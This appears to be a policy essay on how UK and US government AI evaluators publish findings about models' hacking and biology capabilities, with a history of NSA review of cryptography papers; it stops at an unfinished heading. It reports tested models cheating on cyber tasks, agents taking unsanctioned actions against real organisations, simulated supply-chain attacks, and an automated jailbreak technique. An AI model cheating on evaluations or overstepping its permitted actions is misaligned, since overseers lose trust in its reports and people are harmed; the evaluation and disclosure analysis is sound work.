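# How government AI evaluators should publish findings about dangerous offensive capabilities

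## What do government AI evaluators find, and why is it hard to publish?

A state evaluator is a government body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually the newest and most capable ones, to learn what they can do and what harm they could help people cause. Much of the work concerns offensive capability, meaning a model's measured ability to help attack computers, encryption or people. The results can help network defenders, legislators and researchers, but some of the details could also help criminals and hostile states, so the evaluator must decide how much to publish. Cryptographers faced a related problem from the 1970s on, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, sought to review academic papers on encryption before publication.

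### State evaluators and their access to models

The British evaluator, AISI, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading systems. The American evaluator, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that also issues civilian encryption standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the form used in PBS News'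 *AP sources* (2026).

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but testing before release depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Evaluators also need much more access than an ordinary customer has. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI listed a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the power to switch safeguards off, the means to train the model further on chosen tasks, and regular talks with the company's own testers. Evaluators need the safeguards removed because a test of the finished product measures the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards together. Safeguards can also fail, and AISI had found weaknesses in those of every system it tested.

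In return, developers can learn of faults from a tester before release rather than from the press afterwards. SecureBio, a private non-profit that tests models for biological risks, published the dates of one round of testing in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave it access on 26 October, received preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and released the model on 17 November. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused the harmful requests in one of the tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them.

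Ministers want the findings for policy and national security. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI uses its results in its dealings with AI companies, security agencies and foreign counterparts. A state body can also use intelligence about real attackers to design its tests, which a university or private tester usually cannot.

### What the tests measure

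The simplest cyber tests are hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. Software around the model, called a scaffold, lets it run commands, read the results and try again. A program can mark the attempt by checking whether the model produced the flag. AISI also rates each puzzle by how long a human expert would need for it, so it can track the length of task that models can complete over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gave a November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends.

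A puzzle usually isolates one skill, while a cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model must plan an attack, chain many steps together and recover when one fails. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company's internal network and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security staff were watching the network and responding. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have escaped notice in a real company.

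Biology tests start with knowledge and move towards practice. AISI has a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates score around 40 percent and the best models now do far better. It also asks models to write laboratory protocols, marks these out of ten for feasibility, and has had some of them tried in a real laboratory. Uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In one of AISI's, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds compare successes with failures, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would put the AI group at about 54 percent, not 94. Writing a feasible protocol is also still some way from making a weapon. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces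 a preprint on that gap by Stephen Turner, a data scientist with a background in biodefence.

Attacks on encryption come in two kinds. AISI mentions testing whether models can bypass cryptographic checks, which generally means finding a mistake in how a program uses encryption. A harder test gives the model the published design of an encryption scheme and asks for a way to break it with less computation than the best known attack. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes up to 2^128 guesses. A method that needed 2^100 steps would be a mathematical advance, but no computer could finish running it, so "the model broke the cipher" could describe either an urgent threat or a purely theoretical result. Testers can check a claimed attack on a scaled-down version with short keys. Unlike the flag in a capture-the-flag test, the attack may be new to the testers, and it may work against everyone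 who uses the scheme.

### Capability, vulnerability and exploit

Public discussion often confuses vulnerabilities, exploits and capabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular piece of software or encryption scheme. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. A capability is how reliably a model can find vulnerabilities, write exploits or do similar work. The ExploitBench benchmark is designed to keep the three separate. The tester gives the model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

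A single test can produce all three. OpenAI reported that its Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It then built a private version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. The test gave OpenAI a score for the model, two live vulnerabilities, and an attack that used them.

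Software security has a settled routine for vulnerabilities, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. OpenAI was doing the first part with its two flaws. Once users have installed the fix, the exploit loses most of its value. A capability can't be repaired in this way, because the developer can tighten the safeguards on its own product but other models catch up. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

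### The five parts of a finding

Suppose a government evaluator builds a copy of a small company's office network. It gives a model an ordinary employee's login and asks it to read one marked file on the payroll machine. The model succeeds in fourteen of twenty attempts. The evaluator now has five kinds of information, which the table lists from least to most hazardous.

| Part | In this test | A defender can | A scientist can | An attacker can |
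|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | The model can take over a small office network without human help | Bring forward repairs and spending | Ask for the evidence | Conclude that such a model is worth trying |
| Score with its uncertainty | 14 of 20, or 70%; 95% confidence interval 46% to 88% | Judge how dependable the attack is | Compare models and allow for chance | Estimate how many attempts to pay for |
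| Description of the tasks | Twelve machines, office software a few months out of date, no security staff on watch | Compare the test network with their own | Build a similar test and see whether the headline follows from it | Learn which sorts of network are soft |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools, computing budget and expert help used to draw the capability out | Run the same exercise on their own network | Repeat the experiment and look for a higher score | Copy work that took specialists weeks |
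| Working output | Full logs, with the commands and attack code | Find and close the exact holes | Confirm that the model did what the evaluator reported | Reuse the code wherever the same holes exist |

Even a perfect score should be published with error bars. If a model succeeds in all of *n* attempts, the lower end of the usual exact 95 percent interval is the success rate *p* for which *p*^*n* = 0.025. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives a *p* of about 74 percent. That rate is still alarming, but it is far from certainty. The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, not for a badly built network or a better prompt that nobody tried.

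The order of hazard in the table is a rule of thumb. Attack code that works only on an invented program in a simulated network is nearly harmless, while a good elicitation method may work on the next model and against other targets. Sometimes the main finding is more dangerous than the details. For example, announcing that a named encryption scheme has a weakness shows capable mathematicians where to look. Lara Thurnherr of King's College London argues more generally in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) that leaked results can steer hostile or competing groups towards research they would not have thought promising.

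Publication is hard because the details that make a finding more useful also make it more hazardous. A network manager who reads only the headline cannot tell whether the test network resembled the company's own. A scientist who has the headline and the score can quote them, but needs the tasks and the elicitation method to check them. Those details are also the ones that start to save an attacker real effort.

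### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

The most obvious reason to publish is to warn people who can still act. In the same week as the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to all organisations. Another reason is to inform policy. A legislature deciding whether to restrict a technology needs evidence that both its members and their critics can read.

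Replication matters more in this field than in most because a capability score depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. Another team using the same protocol might double the score. AISI concedes that its methods are still far from drawing out of a model what a well-motivated attacker could.

Publication also exposes mistakes. Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and cheating can let a model pass a task it should have failed. On Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the error, so Thesis9 could report it.

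However, publishing risks helping attackers, especially if it reveals the elicitation method or the working output. Thurnherr warns that evaluators' techniques for drawing out dangerous capabilities could help people who want to use those capabilities. Publication also spoils tests. Once questions and answers are online, they can enter the training data of later models, and those models' scores then partly reflect memory. OpenAI had this kind of doubt about its perfect ExploitBench score, and AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its test questions.

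The last reason publishing is hard is that findings can reveal developers' secrets. Pre-release access shows the evaluator unreleased products and details of how safeguards work. Thurnherr notes that where no law compels a company to share these, it may stop if it loses trust in the evaluator. The evaluator therefore has its own interest in keeping the secrets, since without access it would have no findings to publish.

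Each of these reasons justifies withholding only some parts of a finding. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold attack code but a poor reason to omit a confidence interval. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, which justifies keeping them private but hardly justifies withholding the number of questions or the starting conditions. Citing "security" therefore does little to explain why an evaluator withheld an entire report.

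The vagueness helps anyone who wants to withhold a result for a different reason. A bad result may embarrass the evaluator, or a minister who has praised the developer or opposed regulation. The UK government's factsheet lists "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI among the benefits of AISI's work, and officials who want that kind of proof will welcome some results more than others. An official could withhold a result to avoid embarrassment and cite any of the respectable reasons instead, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference without seeing the withheld material.

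ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report establishes why publication stopped, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was the danger of the findings, caution, staffing or politics. AISI, by contrast, published an *Incident Report* on its own failure in August 2026, a week after discovering the problem. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

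The comparison with cryptography is limited because a state evaluator decides whether to publish its own results, while the NSA wanted to restrain papers that other people had written. Those researchers had drafts, careers that depended on publication, and rights they could assert in public, so the agency had to persuade them or find a law that would stop them. A state evaluator's scientists are government employees, and if their superiors shelve a report, the public may never learn that it existed. Private testers and the developers themselves do publish on some of the same models, which gives outsiders something to compare. But private testers, like state evaluators, depend on the developer for access before release, and neither they nor the developers have the intelligence about real attackers that a state can use.

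## What do government evaluators publish now, and what do they hold back?

AISI and CAISI differ more in which models they publish reports on than in how much detail they include. AISI publishes reports on the most capable American models and names them. CAISI tests models from the same companies, but its recent public reports are about Chinese models. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause all public reports, but it published three more by mid-September.

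### AISI's move from code names to named models

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and checked how well their safeguards held. AISI identified the models only by code names. Readers could learn roughly what the best systems could do, but customers couldn't tell whether the results applied to a product they used, and outsiders couldn't tell which developer to press for fixes.

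Six months later AISI began naming the models it evaluated. It and its American counterpart published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled two years of evaluations to show trends across the field. Those trends are useful to a legislator who wants to know how fast the field is advancing, but they don't much help someone decide whether to install a particular product.

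In 2026 AISI published several reports on individual models, most of them about hacking. In the spring it covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code and tools that programmers rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. AISI depends on OpenAI for early access, so this report is some evidence that AISI doesn't publish only flattering results, though outsiders can't see what it may have left out.

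AISI also publishes some of its methods. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use, and CAISI now runs tests with it. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems, even though such a technique could help attackers as well as testers.

Other findings reach the public through documents called system cards or model cards, which developers publish with each major model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. But the developer writes the card and may have left out an evaluator's findings.

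### The Kimi K3 report, part by part

The joint report by AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what both bodies were willing to publish in 2026. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Moonshot's permission. AISI and CAISI published their report on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

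The evaluators used ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, and The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the model must take over step by step. The table shows what NIST's version of the report contains for each of the five parts of a finding.

| Part | What the report gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | Kimi K3 is well below the best American models and above GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying | Any estimate of how it would do against a defended network |
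| Score with its uncertainty | ExploitBench: 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Network: step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Confidence intervals for the network results |
| Description of the tasks | 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome component. A network of about 20 machines that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with no defenders and a deliberately planted way through | The software on the machines and the content of the 32 steps |
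| Elicitation method | 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Outer safeguards switched off on the American models | The prompts, the agent software and any expert help |
| Working output | A count of the tasks on which each model reached each stage of an exploit | Logs, commands and exploit code |

Most of the omissions concern the most hazardous material. The report also includes a detailed result that helps defenders without helping attackers. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker chooses) on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

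Leaving out confidence intervals is harder to defend, since publishing them would reveal nothing an attacker could use. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts has an exact 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 45 percent. The two most reliable models in the report finished the network in six and seven attempts out of ten, and the interval for six is 26 to 88 percent. These intervals overlap, so the completion counts alone are weak evidence that Kimi K3 differs from those models, and the comparison depends more on the average step reached. Readers can calculate the intervals for completions from the published counts, but they would need the result of each run to calculate one for the average step.

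The missing elicitation details also make it hard to tell why scores differ. The joint report puts GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published six days earlier, gives 21.4 percent. The difference is small, but the joint report doesn't explain it, and it could come from the prompts, the computing budget or the scoring. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes the measured capability, so an outsider comparing two scores needs to know how much each tester allowed.

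### CAISI's reports before the halt

CAISI published its first large assessment of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 measures. The American models did better on most, and CAISI warned of security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and censorship in their answers.

CAISI's evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. It had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the tests used material that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

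CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to combine the results of 16 benchmarks into one ranking of 35 models. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the scores, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

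This report disclosed more about the elicitation method than the one on Kimi K3. CAISI named the agent software and the hardware, gave the budget for each kind of task, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It withheld the contents of PortBench, a programming test of its own.

These public reports were a small part of CAISI's work even before the White House ordered it to stop publishing model evaluations. ExecutiveGov, covering the testing agreements NIST announced in spring 2026, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's list of CAISI's releases contains only a handful of model assessments, alongside guidance documents and partnership announcements. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) mistakenly says the agency published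 more than 40 evaluations before the halt.

The administration also did not disclose the details of its agreements with developers, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June instruction

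On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

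Under the same section, the agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public anything. It also does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. One sentence covers the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing, and the next begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This most naturally means that the director decides which models are covered, but Senator Ted Budd read it in a letter as also letting the director decide about sharing (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

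The order pairs the secret benchmark with a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Developers can decline to join the framework, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never hear the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company has no choice about the "covered frontier model" label.

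Section 2 of the order sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies work together to look for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes, so the people who can repair a flaw will hear about it. Nobody has a comparable right to be told how good a model is at finding flaws, although a hospital or a bank might plan its defences differently if it knew.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it names CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as a body that the others must consult. The instruction to stop publishing came separately, and the public knows of it through the press. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources. According to the Journal, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government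 put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI already did.

### Reports after the halt

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026. According to CAISI's web page, it released the report on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. CAISI published another report, on GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to Anthropic's analysis of that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

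The Kimi K3 report is the hardest of these to reconcile with a complete halt. It appeared before the 60 days had run out, while the government was still putting the order into effect. It was also published on an official American website, so AISI was not just going ahead alone. Either the instruction never covered models of this kind or someone made an exception, and the administration has not explained which. The nine days between the completion and release of the GLM-5.2 report could reflect a new clearance step, but ordinary editing could explain them equally well, since the report is dated 8 July and contains a stock-market figure from 17 July.

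The 21-page GLM-5.2 report compares the model with American ones on hacking, general ability and safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused when CAISI had it build exploits as an agent. CAISI says its private test of those questions has 30 requests on subjects such as attack planning and sabotage. For the matching biology test, it gives neither the number of questions nor their subjects. Describing the subjects might help someone with bad intentions, but giving the number of questions wouldn't.

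NIST's list shows that CAISI still publishes some work, although an Associated Press article carried by ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. Besides the three assessments, CAISI has issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The AP also reported that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd had already written to the White House on 26 June.

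The AP's account of CAISI's weakness is better supported. The agency receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. An agency with so little money and such unstable leadership might publish less even if nobody told it to, so having few publications doesn't prove that its findings are being suppressed.

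### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies met the order's deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House then declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for its release. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

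Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blanked out nearly all of the substance. The first page showed little except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussion.

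The two sides reached an agreement in September on further documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to Protect Democracy declining to produce key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The released pages contain almost nothing about how the government tests models, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether the redactions protect anything dangerous.

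### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration has not published a full defence of its secrecy, but the order and the press reports give most of the argument. Section 1 of the order presents advanced AI as creating new national security problems that no single agency can handle, and commits the government to protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries. The Journal linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the work "a whole-of-government effort". On this view, several agencies are building one system, so it makes sense for one of them to stop issuing its own verdicts until the system is ready.

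There are also practical arguments for secrecy. Developers may hand over unreleased models more readily if they know the government will keep the results to itself. A secret test is harder to train for, and a developer who knew the exact threshold for a covered model could try to keep its model just below it. The NSA can also build tests from what it knows about foreign hackers, and publishing those tests would reveal how it knows. Even Budd, who opposed the halt, called the NSA's expertise critical and supported giving it a role.

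He objected that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", wording that would still allow it to withhold a lot.

Other critics worry more about power. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises questions about who evaluates the most powerful systems, on what terms, and who learns the results, and argues that the secrecy will weaken trust in the United States at home and abroad. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, called secret criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and a source of avoidable mistakes. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others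 in the same article thought working more closely with the White House could bring the agency more prominence and money.

Events in 2026 gave some support to the worry about power. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little. These decisions had no published evaluation behind them, so outsiders couldn't compare them with the evidence.

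The administration's arguments for secrecy are strongest for the benchmark. Its questions, the methods for drawing out a model's abilities and any intelligence behind them would be less useful if published, and some of them would help attackers. The arguments are much weaker for the framework. A hacker gains almost nothing from knowing how a company submits a model, which officials review it or how the company can appeal, and keeping these rules secret could do considerable harm to small developers who have not seen them. The order already made the 30-day period public without obvious harm. If the framework contains sensitive thresholds, the government could remove them and release the rest.

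### Foreign and domestic models

Judging by the public record, CAISI reports more readily on foreign models than on American ones. Every CAISI model assessment discussed here is of a Chinese model. NIST's list includes no report specifically on an American model since the joint evaluations of late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Throughout that period, it was also testing unreleased American models.

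CAISI does publish results for American models, but for comparison in reports about Chinese ones. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, all with their outer safeguards switched off. A month after the reported halt, then, CAISI published numbers on the hacking ability of the same family of models that had reportedly alarmed the White House. It made no headline claim about any of the American models, so a network manager who wanted to know what Mythos could do would have had to find that appendix.

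National rivalry could explain the pattern. Officials in Washington welcome a report that an American model leads a Chinese one by eight months, and Budd's letter praised CAISI for this kind of public comparison. They are less happy to see a report that an American model can take over a company network, especially in an administration that wants to avoid burdening the industry.

There is also an innocent explanation, which is that the Chinese models have open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no permission and had no confidential access to protect. Anyone else could test the same model, so withholding the results would have kept little from an attacker. Other governments have also published findings on open models. Japan's AI safety institute published a detailed report on GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code on 30 October,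 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AISI published a comparison of open and closed models in July.

Both explanations predict the same reports, because the foreign models that CAISI covered were open and the leading American ones were closed. A CAISI report on an open American model or a closed Chinese one would help show which explanation is right. Confidential access doesn't rule out publication, since AISI has early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and still publishes named reports on them.

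However, OpenAI and Anthropic are not British companies. The closest British equivalent is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. AISI extended its partnership with the company in December 2025. No title in AISI's publication list names a Google model, though reports that cover several models may include them. This is weak evidence of favouritism, but AISI's record does not yet show how it would handle an alarming result about a company that British ministers regard as their own.

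When CAISI and AISI both publish on the same model, readers can check one's findings against the other's. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In its July comparison, AISI reached the same conclusion for its shorter cyber tasks, but placed the model level with the older Opus 4.5 on another set of tests. The agreement gives readers more reason to believe the result, and the difference shows them that the model's ranking depends on the test. Outsiders can't make this comparison for an American model if only one of the two has published on it.

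### Who sees a new model first

The White House has reportedly asked for US testers to see new models before AISI does. The executive order already offers the American government access before a developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners", but it doesn't define those partners. If they include AISI, a developer that follows the framework could withhold a model from AISI for up to 30 days while American officials examine it. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it treats AISI this way.

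The order in which evaluators get access to a model affects what the public learns. In April 2024 the US and UK governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and reports naming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within the year. If CAISI or the NSA now goes first and AISI receives the model shortly before its release, AISI, which publishes more, will have less time to test it. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report. AISI could still test the model after release, but its warning would then not reach defenders before attackers had access to the model.

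One argument for the American request is that the leading developers are American, and a government might reasonably want to know about a dangerous product made on its own territory before a foreign government does, even an allied one. This supports telling the American government first, but it doesn't require keeping the findings secret afterwards.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union has legal powers to examine models, while Britain and the United States rely mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they obtain confidential to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security.

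Companies are mainly responsible for publication. Developers can sign the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must send the AI Office a detailed report on each model that could cause large-scale harm. They must also publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, but they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive business information. The summary need only describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, so it may contain little more than a headline claim. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but the confidentiality rules limit what the office can tell the public about the differences.

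## What happened when the NSA sought to review cryptography papers before publication?

Between 1977 and 1989, US officials used export law, patent law, research grants and prepublication review to try to control what academic cryptographers disclosed. The legal threats and secrecy orders usually failed within months. Prepublication review, in which researchers voluntarily sent papers to the NSA before they appeared in print, was still running in 1996. In December 2026 the press reported that the NSA was considering new controls on cryptography research that uses AI.

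### The 1977 letter to the IEEE

Until the 1970s the NSA dominated American cryptography and the government kept the most advanced techniques secret, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical system for encrypting and signing messages. The NSA had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, according to an internal agency history declassified in 2009, though it accepted that they had worked without access to secret material.

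In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, received a letter from one of its members, Joseph Meyer. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on cryptography, and Meyer warned that the society and the speakers could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to be an NSA employee.

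The State Department's arms regulations treated encryption devices as munitions and required a licence to export them or related technical data. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that the definition of technical data was broad enough to cover any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of significant military use. Officials could also treat a talk inside the United States as an export if foreigners were able to hear it. On that reading, a mathematician who described a new cipher at Cornell without a licence risked a fine of up to $100,000 and two years in prison.

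The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university would pay for a professor's legal defence but might not pay for a student's, so Hellman presented the work of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. The government prosecuted nobody. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from 1977 to 1981, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. The letter is therefore poor evidence of an NSA policy, but it still changed who spoke at the symposium, because neither the students nor Stanford could be sure what the law allowed.

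In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that it considered the regulations unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow one. But the department's memorandum was internal and not binding, and the State Department left the regulations in force.

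### The secrecy orders of 1978

Officials had a more direct power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office issue a secrecy order forbidding an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to reveal the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons, set no end date and did not explain whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and two fellow engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap telephone scrambler they planned to sell.

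Both orders led to protests and wide press coverage. The Patent Office rescinded Davida's in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined invention secrecy, public cryptography and the rules for secret atomic data in a single report. The atomic rules were much stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private scientist with no government money. Congress had passed no comparable law for cryptography.

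A secrecy order was also limited to people who sought a patent, so the Patent Office could not use one to stop professors who simply published their work.

### The dispute over Adleman's grant

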